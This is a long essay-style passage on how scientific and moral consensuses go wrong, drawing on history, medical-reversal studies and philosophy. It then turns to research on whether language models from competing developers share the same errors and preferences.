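Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' prominence made outsiders reluctant to challenge them. The effect was larger when the star had been more eminent. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. The effect seemed smaller where the star's co-authors worked closely together or sat on grant panels, but these comparisons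 are less certain.

This supports part of Planck's remark, since a leader's death can open a field to new ideas. It does not show that the old ideas were false. The newcomers were not necessarily young, and their papers rarely overturned what the subfield had believed. They had moved from other work, so their total output did not increase. The results might not apply outside the academic life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues say that earlier tests found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

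The long-lived scientific errors fit Planck's principle even less well. Theophilus Painter, who had established the count of 48 human chromosomes, lived for 13 years after biologists accepted 46. Harold Jeffreys rejected continental drift until he died in 1989, two decades after most geologists had accepted it. In both cases, many scientists changed their minds when they saw good enough evidence.

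### What came from outside?

Most of these consensuses ended only when something new came from outside the assumptions the institutions shared. The table lists the main contribution in each case and roughly how long it took to have an effect.

| Mistaken consensus | What came from outside | Time until wide acceptance or repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have 48 chromosomes | A new way to prepare cells | About a year |
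| Continents do not move | Magnetic surveys of the sea floor | A few years after the 1966 measurements |
| The speed of light is about 299,776 km/s | New methods of measurement | A few years |
| Babies should sleep on their fronts | Comparisons of dead and living babies in many countries, later pooled | A few years from the late 1980s, but over 20 from the first study |
| Common respiratory infections are not airborne | A pandemic, and scientists who studied airborne particles | Under two years from their 2020 letter to the WHO's use of "airborne" |
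| Acid and stress cause most ulcers | A pathologist's observation, followed by trials of antibiotics | About ten years from the first report, one from the 1993 trial |
| The state may sterilise the "unfit" | People who insisted on consent, and some court rulings | About 40 years after genetics had undermined the main scientific argument |

Factual errors usually ended quickly once someone produced evidence of a kind the other side already trusted. The sterilisation laws took much longer to end, since no measurement could settle whether the state had the right to sterilise people. The date from which we start counting is partly a matter of choice, because we know in hindsight which evidence proved decisive. Geologists took more than fifty years to accept continental drift if we count from Wegener's first proposal.

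Being an outsider was rarely enough to succeed. Wegener was a meteorologist, and American geologists rejected both his conclusion and his way of arguing for it. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won doctors over more quickly because anyone could test their idea by giving patients antibiotics. The newcomers in Azoulay and colleagues' study brought ideas from elsewhere but applied them to questions the field already cared about.

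Advice on infant sleep is a partial exception, because researchers mainly needed to do more studies of a familiar kind and combine the results.

Disasters had mixed effects. Covid-19 made health authorities reconsider how infections spread, but specialists in airborne particles were already there to explain what was wrong with the old theory. Without such specialists, a disaster may only persuade an institution to apply the same theory more carefully.

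Institutions sometimes prevented harm by rejecting a policy without correcting the mistaken belief behind it. The British Parliament rejected voluntary sterilisation in 1931, although many educated Britons still believed that mental deficiency was mostly hereditary and becoming more common.

### Which differences between institutions helped?

Using different methods helped most with factual errors. Tjio and Levan grew cells in culture, while other researchers used slices of testes. The physicists who measured the magnetism of the sea floor did not depend on the fossils that geologists had argued about for decades. Different training could also help. Lionel Penrose, who had studied both psychology and medicine, looked for many causes of mental disability, while eugenicists had looked for only one.

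Different moral traditions protected people even when the science was wrong. Catholics and the British labour movement opposed sterilisation for reasons that did not depend on genetics, so they could object before better evidence arrived. But a group that objects to a policy on principle will reject it even when its factual basis is sound.

Having more institutions of the same kind helped much less. At least 40 studies confirmed the wrong number of chromosomes, mostly by similar methods. Pearson's and Davenport's laboratories competed fiercely, but both men wanted eugenics to succeed. Having 48 state legislatures did not reliably protect Americans from sterilisation either.

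## How often is a consensus wrong, and can the error be recognised at the time?

Eugenics and the rejection of continental drift are famous because they were mistakes. Historians have much less reason to write about claims that scientists agreed on and got right, such as that blood circulates. So we can't use a list of famous errors to work out how often a consensus is wrong, because we don't know how many correct consensuses there were in the same period. The list also leaves out errors that nobody has discovered yet.

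To estimate how often a consensus is wrong, someone would have to choose a set of accepted claims without knowing which were wrong, and then test them all. The closest attempts are in medicine, where researchers have counted how often studies of established treatments find that the treatments don't work.

### How often do trials overturn medical practice?

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of original articles in one leading journal and found 1,344 about a medical practice. Most of these tested something new, but 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of those 363 (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, a result the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 confirmed that the practice worked, and the rest were inconclusive. Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits*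 (2013) identifies the journal as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and adds that the team did not claim to have the final word on any practice.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) did the same with 3,017 randomised trials and found 396 reversals. One concerned women whose waters break early, but after 34 weeks of pregnancy. The American and British colleges of obstetricians supported delivering the baby at once, mainly to prevent infection. In a trial with more than 1,800 women, 2% of babies had sepsis after immediate delivery and 3% after waiting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The babies whose mothers waited had less trouble breathing.

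A third count, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, covers cancer treatment.

| Journals and years | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 (one of them only from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

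The first two rates differ largely because of what the researchers counted as established. In the 2013 study, 27% of the articles on medical practice tested an established practice, compared with 54% of the trials in the 2019 study. But reversals made up similar shares of the totals, at 11% of all the articles in the first study and 13% of all the trials in the second. In the 2019 study, Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even intermittently. One of the paper's peer reviewers worried that this was too permissive. Some of these practices never had the support of most doctors, so a reversal is not always evidence of a mistaken consensus.

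Some reversals may also be wrong. The list includes annual mammograms for women in their forties, because a trial with about 161,000 women found no significant effect on deaths from breast cancer. But the trial is only weak evidence that mammograms don't help, since there were 17% fewer such deaths among the women offered them, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 of 100 tested practices work and that a trial detects a real benefit 80% of the time. The trials would miss the benefit of 14 good practices and correctly find no benefit in nearly all of the 30 useless ones, so about a third of the apparent reversals would be mistakes. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews to check their results, and these confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. If we count only those, the share falls from 24% to about 13%.

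### Why the tested practices are not typical

Doctors rarely run a large trial of something they are sure about. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, recommend that trials start with the practices that have the weakest evidence. This is a sensible use of research money, but it makes the failure rate among tested practices a poor guide to medicine as a whole.

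Suppose that 200 of 1,000 practices are doubtful and that 40% of these don't work, while only 2% of the other 800 don't work. If researchers test only the doubtful ones, they will reverse 40% of the practices they test, although just under 10% of all 1,000 don't work. Journals may widen this gap if they prefer to publish surprising results.

However, we can't assume that the untested practices are sound. Prasad and Ioannidis cite a survey of systematic reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of treatments, and another study in which 48% of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations were based only on expert opinion. Ioannidis told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had long ago adopted many of the practices that later failed, on little or no evidence. If so, many untested practices may be no better than those that failed.

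Researchers found hundreds of mistaken medical practices in a few journals, but these counts don't give a rate for all of medicine, let alone for other sciences.

A negative trial does not always end a practice. In 2007 a trial found that opening narrowed heart arteries with stents was no better than good medical treatment as a first step for patients with stable chest pain. According to Prasad and Ioannidis, American doctors did 13% fewer of these procedures in the following month, but by 2010 the numbers had returned to their earlier level.

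### Will today's scientific theories go the same way as yesterday's?

Philosophers have a more general argument, called the pessimistic induction. Larry Laudan gave the best-known version in 1981. He listed theories that explained and predicted a good deal before scientists rejected them, including the theories that heat is a fluid and that light travels through an invisible ether. Scientists accept today's theories for the same kinds of reasons, so according to the argument they will probably reject many of these too.

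Laudan's argument has the same selection problem as a list of famous errors, because he picked his examples instead of sampling. It is also stronger for deep theories than for ordinary facts. Physicists have changed their minds about what light is, but no one expects them to overturn the finding that the Moon is smaller than the Earth.

In 2006 Kyle Stanford proposed a version of the argument that depends less on counting. Scientists often accept a theory because it is the best one they can think of. If the evidence rules out four of five theories, the fifth is true only if the true theory was among the five. Stanford argued that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the earlier evidence just as well. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that each part of a parent's body sheds particles that help to form the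 same part in the child. Stanford argued that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material.

Institutions can all examine the evidence carefully and independently and still agree on the wrong answer if none of them has thought of the right one. The number of institutions that agree is therefore not enough to show that a consensus is correct.

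### Vickers's test for claims that will last

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, is much more optimistic. He recommends ignoring the scientific evidence, which few people can assess, and looking only at the community of scientists. He calls a claim "future-proof" if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community would call it a scientific fact. According to Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, those scientists must also be willing to state it without hedging. Vickers says no claim that met this test has ever been overturned.

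Neither eugenics nor the rejection of continental drift is a good counterexample. We can't know exactly what share of geneticists in 1925 would have called hereditary feeble-mindedness a fact, but it was very unlikely to be 95%, because Thomas Hunt Morgan and Herbert Jennings were disputing the main claims in print. American geologists came closer to unanimity in rejecting drift, but the test requires an international community, and drift had serious defenders in Switzerland, South Africa and Australia.

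The belief that humans have 48 chromosomes is a harder case. Textbooks stated it as fact for three decades, and dozens of studies appeared to confirm it. Vickers could reply that few people worked on human chromosomes and that they mostly used the same methods. That is true, but it shows the test depends heavily on what counts as a large and diverse community.

Nineteenth-century physics raises the same difficulty. Nearly all physicists accepted Newton's mechanics, which Einstein later showed to be only approximately right. Most of them were well-off European men, but blaming the error on their lack of diversity seems too convenient unless there is some reason to think that a more varied group would have doubted Newton. If we decide that a community was not diverse only after finding its mistake, diversity can never fail as a test of whether a consensus is reliable.

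Even a perfect record would not rule out a small failure rate. If 300 unrelated claims had met the test long ago and each had a 1% chance of failing, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99 to the 300th power) that all of them survived. Many claims that pass today are also fairly new, so scientists have had less time to find errors in them.

Still, Vickers's test is useful because it is so demanding. A reader in the 1920s who applied it would not have treated the eugenicists' claims as settled. But it does not help with the many claims that perhaps 70% or 80% of experts believe, and governments and doctors often have to act on those.

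### Are we making a terrible moral mistake now?

People who supported slavery or compulsory sterilisation often thought they were doing right. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably doing something comparable without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. The underlying mistake can be moral or factual, so he would not need to decide which kind was behind eugenics.

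Williams's first argument generalises from the past. Nearly every society we know of has oppressed people because of race, sex, religion or birth, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams points out that his parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if his generation were the first to get everything right.

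His second argument is that there are many ways to be wrong. We might be mistaken about animals, abortion, prisons, world poverty or what we owe to future generations. Suppose we are 95% sure that we are not catastrophically wrong about each of 15 independent questions like these. The probability that we have avoided catastrophic error on all 15 is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be catastrophically wrong about at least one.

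The result depends heavily on how confident we are in each answer. If we were 99% sure of each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 14%. The result also depends on whether the judgements are independent. If all 15 rested on a single assumption that had a 5% chance of being false, and were right otherwise, the chance would be 5% however long the list was. Williams replies that some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which would make the total higher. Both effects are probably real, and it is hard to say which is larger.

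The objection that the first argument undermines itself does little to weaken it. The objection is that we judge past societies by our own values, so if those values are probably wrong, we can't trust our verdict on the past. But either that verdict is right and the past was full of moral catastrophes, or it is wrong and we are badly mistaken about slavery and torture now.

A more promising argument is that far more people can now vote, publish and go to court than in earlier societies, so ours should notice sooner when it is harming them. Slaves, and women like Carrie Buck, had little chance to say publicly what others were doing to them. This difference is a good reason to think that the past record overstates our risk of wronging people who can complain. The argument does not cover animals or people who do not exist yet, and Williams's list includes both. Williams also assumes that there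 are moral truths to be wrong about, which moral relativists deny.

The argument gives good reason to take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, but it does not show that one is more likely than not. Williams suggests that societies should treat moral and intellectual progress as urgent, and keep some resources and flexibility so they can change quickly when they discover a mistake.

### Were there warning signs?

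The historian Naomi Oreskes thinks outsiders can often tell when a supposed scientific consensus is unreliable. According to Kuykendall, her book *Why Trust Science?* examines five cases that sceptics have used to argue against trusting science, and finds that each had warning signs at the time. Experts disagreed, the evidence was poor, or scientists ignored data they already had.

Besides eugenics and continental drift, she discusses the "limited energy" theory of the nineteenth-century American doctor Edward Clarke. Clarke, who had studied only seven women, argued that higher education harmed women because study used up energy that their bodies needed for reproduction. The fourth case is the claim that there was no good evidence linking hormonal contraception to depression, and the fifth is a series of recent reports that flossing does not improve dental health.

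In the last two cases, unlike the others, Oreskes criticises people for demanding one kind of evidence and dismissing the rest. For instance, researchers can't run a double-blind trial of flossing, because people know whether they are flossing. These cases show how a narrow idea of method can mislead people, but they are less useful for understanding how a whole profession comes to believe something false.

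Oreskes also says that when scientists seemed to agree on a false claim, there was usually informed dissent and therefore no real consensus. This makes consensus look more reliable partly by narrowing what the word means. Even with that dissent, someone who asked American geologists in 1930 whether continents drift would have received a wrong answer from nearly all of them.

The philosopher Boaz Miller asks when knowledge is the best explanation of researchers' agreement, since they may instead agree because they share a bias or a common enemy. He proposes three conditions, all of which must hold. The researchers must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Several kinds of evidence must seem to support their view. The researchers must also be socially diverse, which makes it less likely that a shared interest or prejudice explains the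 agreement.

### What could a reader have noticed in 1925?

A careful reader in 1925 could have found all of Oreskes's warning signs in the case for eugenics. David Heron's attack on the American data had been in print for twelve years, and Walter Lippmann, Joseph Gilman, Jennings and Morgan had since published criticisms of the statistics and the genetics. Other geneticists kept their doubts private, but the published criticisms were enough to justify serious doubt.

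Applying Miller's conditions would have given a less clear answer. Eugenicists did not share concepts and standards. Biometricians and Mendelians disagreed about what counted as good evidence, and many French eugenicists thought that a bad environment could damage heredity.

But family histories, measurements of relatives, intelligence tests and prison statistics all appeared to show that ability and character were inherited. This met Miller's condition, which requires only that different kinds of evidence appear to agree. To see the problem, a reader would have had to notice that none of these methods properly separated heredity from upbringing.

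Social diversity is even harder to judge. Supporters of eugenics included socialists and conservatives from many countries, so they might have seemed diverse to a reader who thought in terms of politics or nationality. But hardly any were poor, and people whom officials called feeble-minded had almost no say. In hindsight, their absence seems to matter more than the range of politics and nationalities, because educated people found it easy to believe that they owed their success to good heredity. An educated reader in 1925 might not have seen this so easily.

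Miller requires all three conditions, so the disagreement over concepts and standards would have been reason enough for the reader not to infer that the consensus reflected knowledge, though it would not have shown that eugenics was false.

### Sound consensuses have critics too

Warning signs such as dissent and weak studies are easy to find once we know that a consensus was wrong, but they accompany true claims as well. Even a distinguished critic is not enough reason to distrust a consensus. Harold Jeffreys never accepted continental drift, and R. A. Fisher, one of the most eminent statisticians of his century, disputed in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer.

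How much a warning sign should worry us depends on how much more often it accompanies false consensuses than true ones. Suppose that 5% of consensuses are mistaken, and that the signs are present in 90% of the mistaken ones and 30% of the sound ones. If we see the signs, the probability of a mistake is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3)

which is about 14%. That is a reason to look more closely, but the consensus is still much more likely to be right than wrong. If we look carefully and see no signs, the probability falls to about 0.7%. With these invented figures, the signs are better at reassuring us about a consensus than at showing that one is false.

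The real figures are unknown. Oreskes's cases suggest that the signs are common around mistaken claims, but someone would have to examine a fair sample of sound claims in the same way to learn how common they are there. If nearly every consensus has some poor studies and a few qualified critics, finding them is only weak evidence that the consensus is wrong.

It may be more useful to look at how defenders of the consensus responded to criticism. Fisher suggested that a genetic tendency might cause both smoking and cancer. If that were the whole explanation, giving up smoking should not lower the risk, but researchers found that it did. Heron's criticism of the data on feeble-mindedness also needed to be answered with evidence, but Reginald Punnett and Fisher went on using Henry Goddard's data after Karl Pearson's laboratory had criticised that too.

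## Do models from competing AI developers make the same mistakes?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Three of the best-known model families come from competing American companies: GPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Researchers can put the same thousands of questions to models from different developers and count how often they give the same wrong answer, whereas historians have to work out from letters and citations whether rival institutions made their errors independently.

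### What developers share

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to follow instructions and give answers people like. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

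*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three reasons why models from competing developers could make similar errors. The developers all pretrain on large parts of the public internet, train with human feedback, and build on the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. Spiro did not test which of these matters most.

Some developers also build on another developer's model. The Tülu 3 models, for example, start from Llama 3.1, a base model made by Meta, according to *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026). Models can also learn from a rival's output. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) says that the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions typically come from human annotators or from leading models. Developers compete on the same tests, too. The two public leaderboards studied in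 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) both use questions from the MMLU family of exams. Staff move between companies as well. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI.

Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that models also differ in size, design details and training procedure. But companies keep much of this secret. Kim and colleagues could find the size and architecture of the openly released models they studied, but often not those of the commercial ones. Nobody outside the companies can check how much their training data overlap, so researchers mostly look for shared causes by comparing the models' answers.

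### How often do two models give the same wrong answer?

Kim and colleagues used existing answers from the two leaderboards. On one, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the other, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

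On Helm, accuracy mattered more than which company made the models. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time if they come from different companies and 62% if they come from the same one. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy raised it by about 5.

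Accurate models might share wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with how they were made. They get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be on questions where one wrong option is very plausible. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, in which case good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Counting companies can overstate the number of independent models. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. They probably have some connection that neither company has announced, unless the leaderboard's records are wrong.

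Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If each is right 90% of the time, this rises to 82%, even though the models are still independent. According to Kim and colleagues, the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to every option.

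Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who use language models to choose applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the 20th power) would have been rejected by every firm. In the simulation, about 20% were. Some of these rejections were correct, because the applicants were unsuitable and 20 good human recruiters would have rejected them too.

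Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have replaced them. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including some from 2026, to see whether models with similar writing also fail in similar ways. They used a file-compression program to measure how similar two models' writing is. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them together in less space than separately. For example, if each text takes up 100 units alone and the two take up 150 together, the distance between them is (150 − 100)/100, or 0.5.

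Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title, and calculated this distance for all 703 pairs of models. They corrected it for how often each character appeared, so that only the order of the text counted. They then measured how often each pair gave identical wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning.

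That relationship is weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in how the pairs ranked. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 and those that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. So choosing models that write differently roughly halved the excess in shared errors. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference.

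### Forecasts of the same events

Spiro's much higher figure comes from forecasting. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. He defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". By the effective-number formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

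This conclusion is too strong, because forecasters who face the same events share the same luck. Suppose that each of many events has a 30% chance of happening, and that two forecasters each say either 10% or 50%, at random and without consulting each other. Their misjudgements are completely unrelated. But whenever an event happens, both were too low, and whenever it doesn't, both were too high. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, to both errors, and each forecaster's own misjudgement adds 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore

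0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84

which is higher than the correlation between the three models.

Luck can't explain the whole result, though. The models' average squared error was between 0.16 and 0.18, while that of the combined forecast of Metaculus's human users was only 0.084 on the same questions. At most about half of the models' error was therefore unavoidable. Removing that much still leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' remaining errors, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This is a rough estimate. The human forecasters could follow the news, but the models saw only the question and some background, and missing the same news would also make their errors similar.

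All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

Spiro thinks the models inherited their biases from people. On questions settled before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasters had been too high or too low on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. He compared only five topics, so this could easily be a coincidence. Newer models have since replaced all three.

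### What would independent models look like?

Researchers who say that models agree too much need a baseline for how much they should agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on that baseline. Monoculture here means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, and so fail together.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, but allowed some questions to be harder than others. They estimated the difficulty of each question and answer option from the models' results. Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On this analysis, the models often failed together just because some questions were hard.

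But when Jo and colleagues repeated the analysis with only OpenAI's models, those also looked unrelated to one another, although they almost certainly have a lot in common. If every model in the sample is similar, a question they all get wrong just looks hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They found the same pattern with 57 simpler models that they had trained to predict people's incomes, where they knew which models were alike.

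They also proved that an analyst can make any pattern of agreement, however strong, look like independence by assuming enough hidden differences between questions. More data of the same kind can't settle the dispute, which is about what to assume.

Allowing for difficulty is useful for testing whether two models are alike in ways that other models are not, but less useful for testing whether one model would notice another's mistake. If several companies had trained models on the biology textbooks of 1950, all the models would have wrongly said that humans have 48 chromosomes. The adjusted analysis would treat the chromosome number as an extremely hard question and show no sign of a shared error.

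### Do models agree when no answer is wrong?

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues also compared models on open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They called this kind of similarity an "Artificial Hivemind".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. River appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptor and pickpocket. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the models were at least as repetitive as it suggested, because one idea dominated.

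Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger objection is to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues used software that turned each answer into a list of numbers and gave every pair of answers a similarity score, and they treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which is enough to make them look similar. Still, pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish the Hivemind, but they leave open whether it is real.

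Parikh (2026) avoids this problem in *The One-Word Census* by asking for single words. He asked 105 models, the latest released in autumn 2026, to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to pick a word. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. Oak was 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer was 95% of the answers for tools. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

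Parikh had lists of people's answers for 20 of his categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. Word frequency did not explain the favourites. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to how common each word is would produce the favourite 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time. When models gave a different answer, they still tended to agree on it. For example, 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup were mustard.

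A model's country of origin made little difference. Parikh's scale measures how unusual a model's answers are, with each extra point meaning that they are half as likely among the other models. American companies' models averaged 1.54 and Chinese companies' models 1.59. Some models had consistent preferences that set them apart, but these differences didn't closely match who made the model. Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times, while most models chose cheddar and apple. Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company and generation, gave much more conventional answers.

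None of these answers is a mistake, since an oak is a tree, and someone who asks for one example may want the most typical one. The census shows that separately built models can strongly favor the same answers, but not that they would share a false belief.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared models with users of a website where readers highlight passages in articles for their own purposes. Eighteen models from 11 companies ranked the sentences in 120 of these articles by importance. In a typical article of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of their top 14 sentences, while two readers shared 4.1 of 14.

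Part of this overlap arose because models and readers both tend to choose sentences in certain positions. After allowing for position and length, the excess agreement was 0.040 for two readers, 0.093 for a typical pair of models, and 0.203 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Models from different countries agreed slightly more than models from the same country.

The comparison is not quite fair to the readers, because they highlighted whatever interested them, while all the models had the same instructions. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe selected the models' sentences in the same way as the readers', the gap between the leading models and the readers fell by half. Both work for Glasp, a company whose business is highlighting.

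Their results also suggest that findings from older models may understate agreement among today's models. Two models from 2024 had an excess agreement of 0.056, compared with 0.178 for two from 2026. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional with successive releases, but Claude became less so in its latest generation. He found no overall trend after controlling for each model's size and price class.

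### Does the similarity begin in pretraining?

If models become alike in post-training, developers could make them more varied by changing that stage. If the similarity comes from pretraining, this will be harder, because developers would have to change what a model learns from most of its training text.

Fortier and colleagues asked 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, to every intermediate version that developers had published of four models. The answers were already very similar after the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Later training on people's preferences made them only slightly more similar. Most of the similarity scores were above 0.7, but this is weak evidence by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically score about that high.

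Fortier and colleagues' other experiments don't depend on such scores. The researchers trained a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which was about time. The model learned the format, and its most common metaphor for time was still a river. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still mostly used rivers and did not adopt the sandwich, whereas a single example of a metaphor it already tended to use made that metaphor much more common. The model began to use an implausible metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it.

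They conclude that post-training reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model already has. In another test, base models also settled on favourite answers when the prompt gave them a few examples. Parikh likewise found that the first step of post-training moved models furthest towards the common answers.

This is good evidence about metaphors, but the training experiments used one fairly small base model and five topics. We also don't know what in the pretraining text creates the preferences. Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appears in the text does not by itself predict which one the model will favour, and Parikh's results on word frequency agree. Nor do we know whether a false factual belief would be as hard to remove as the river metaphor. Developers put much more effort into correcting facts than into varying metaphors.

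### Moral questions

Because moral questions have no agreed answer key, researchers can measure how often models agree with people and with one another, but not how often the models are wrong.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller models on 500 short moral questions, such as whether an action was wrong or an excuse reasonable. Three people from a group of five also answered each question. The three leading models matched the majority human answer 88% to 89% of the time. The models agreed with one another 91% of the time, slightly more than the people did (88%).

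Machidon and colleagues also asked the models and people to choose their reasons from the same lists. If one person thinks an action is wrong because it is harmful and dishonest, and another because it is harmful and unfair, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. The first two rows of the table show the average overlap, and the last two show how often both gave exactly the same reason.

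| What they had to choose | Two people | Two leading models | A person and any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an action wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles that bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The leading models agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, especially on which principles they chose. Agreement between models and people was lowest. Five annotators are too few to represent humanity, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. But if models from three companies reach the same verdict for the same reasons, asking all three adds less than asking three people would.

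*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral verdicts with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of 32 verdicts from forum users, and the researchers collected the same number from each model. When nearly all the users agreed, so did the models. When the users were evenly split, the share of verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable differed between GPT models and users by an average of 34 percentage points. For example, if 16 of 32 users approved, a model might approve 27 times out of 32.

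Combining models from different companies reduced this gap only slightly, to about 30 points. The models' explanations also drew on fewer values. Ten values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of those in the models' explanations but only 35.2% of those in the users'. Users of one forum are hardly typical of people in general. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and o1, have since been replaced, and the newer models that Machidon and colleagues studied also have successors.

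There is less evidence that companies' models differ in moral character. Gemini matched the human majority on 88% of Machidon and colleagues' 100 questions about justice, ChatGPT on 85% and Claude on 82%. These differences are too small to show much on so few questions. Parikh also cites a project by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which found that models from different developers gave nearly identical preference rankings when they had to choose between outcomes.

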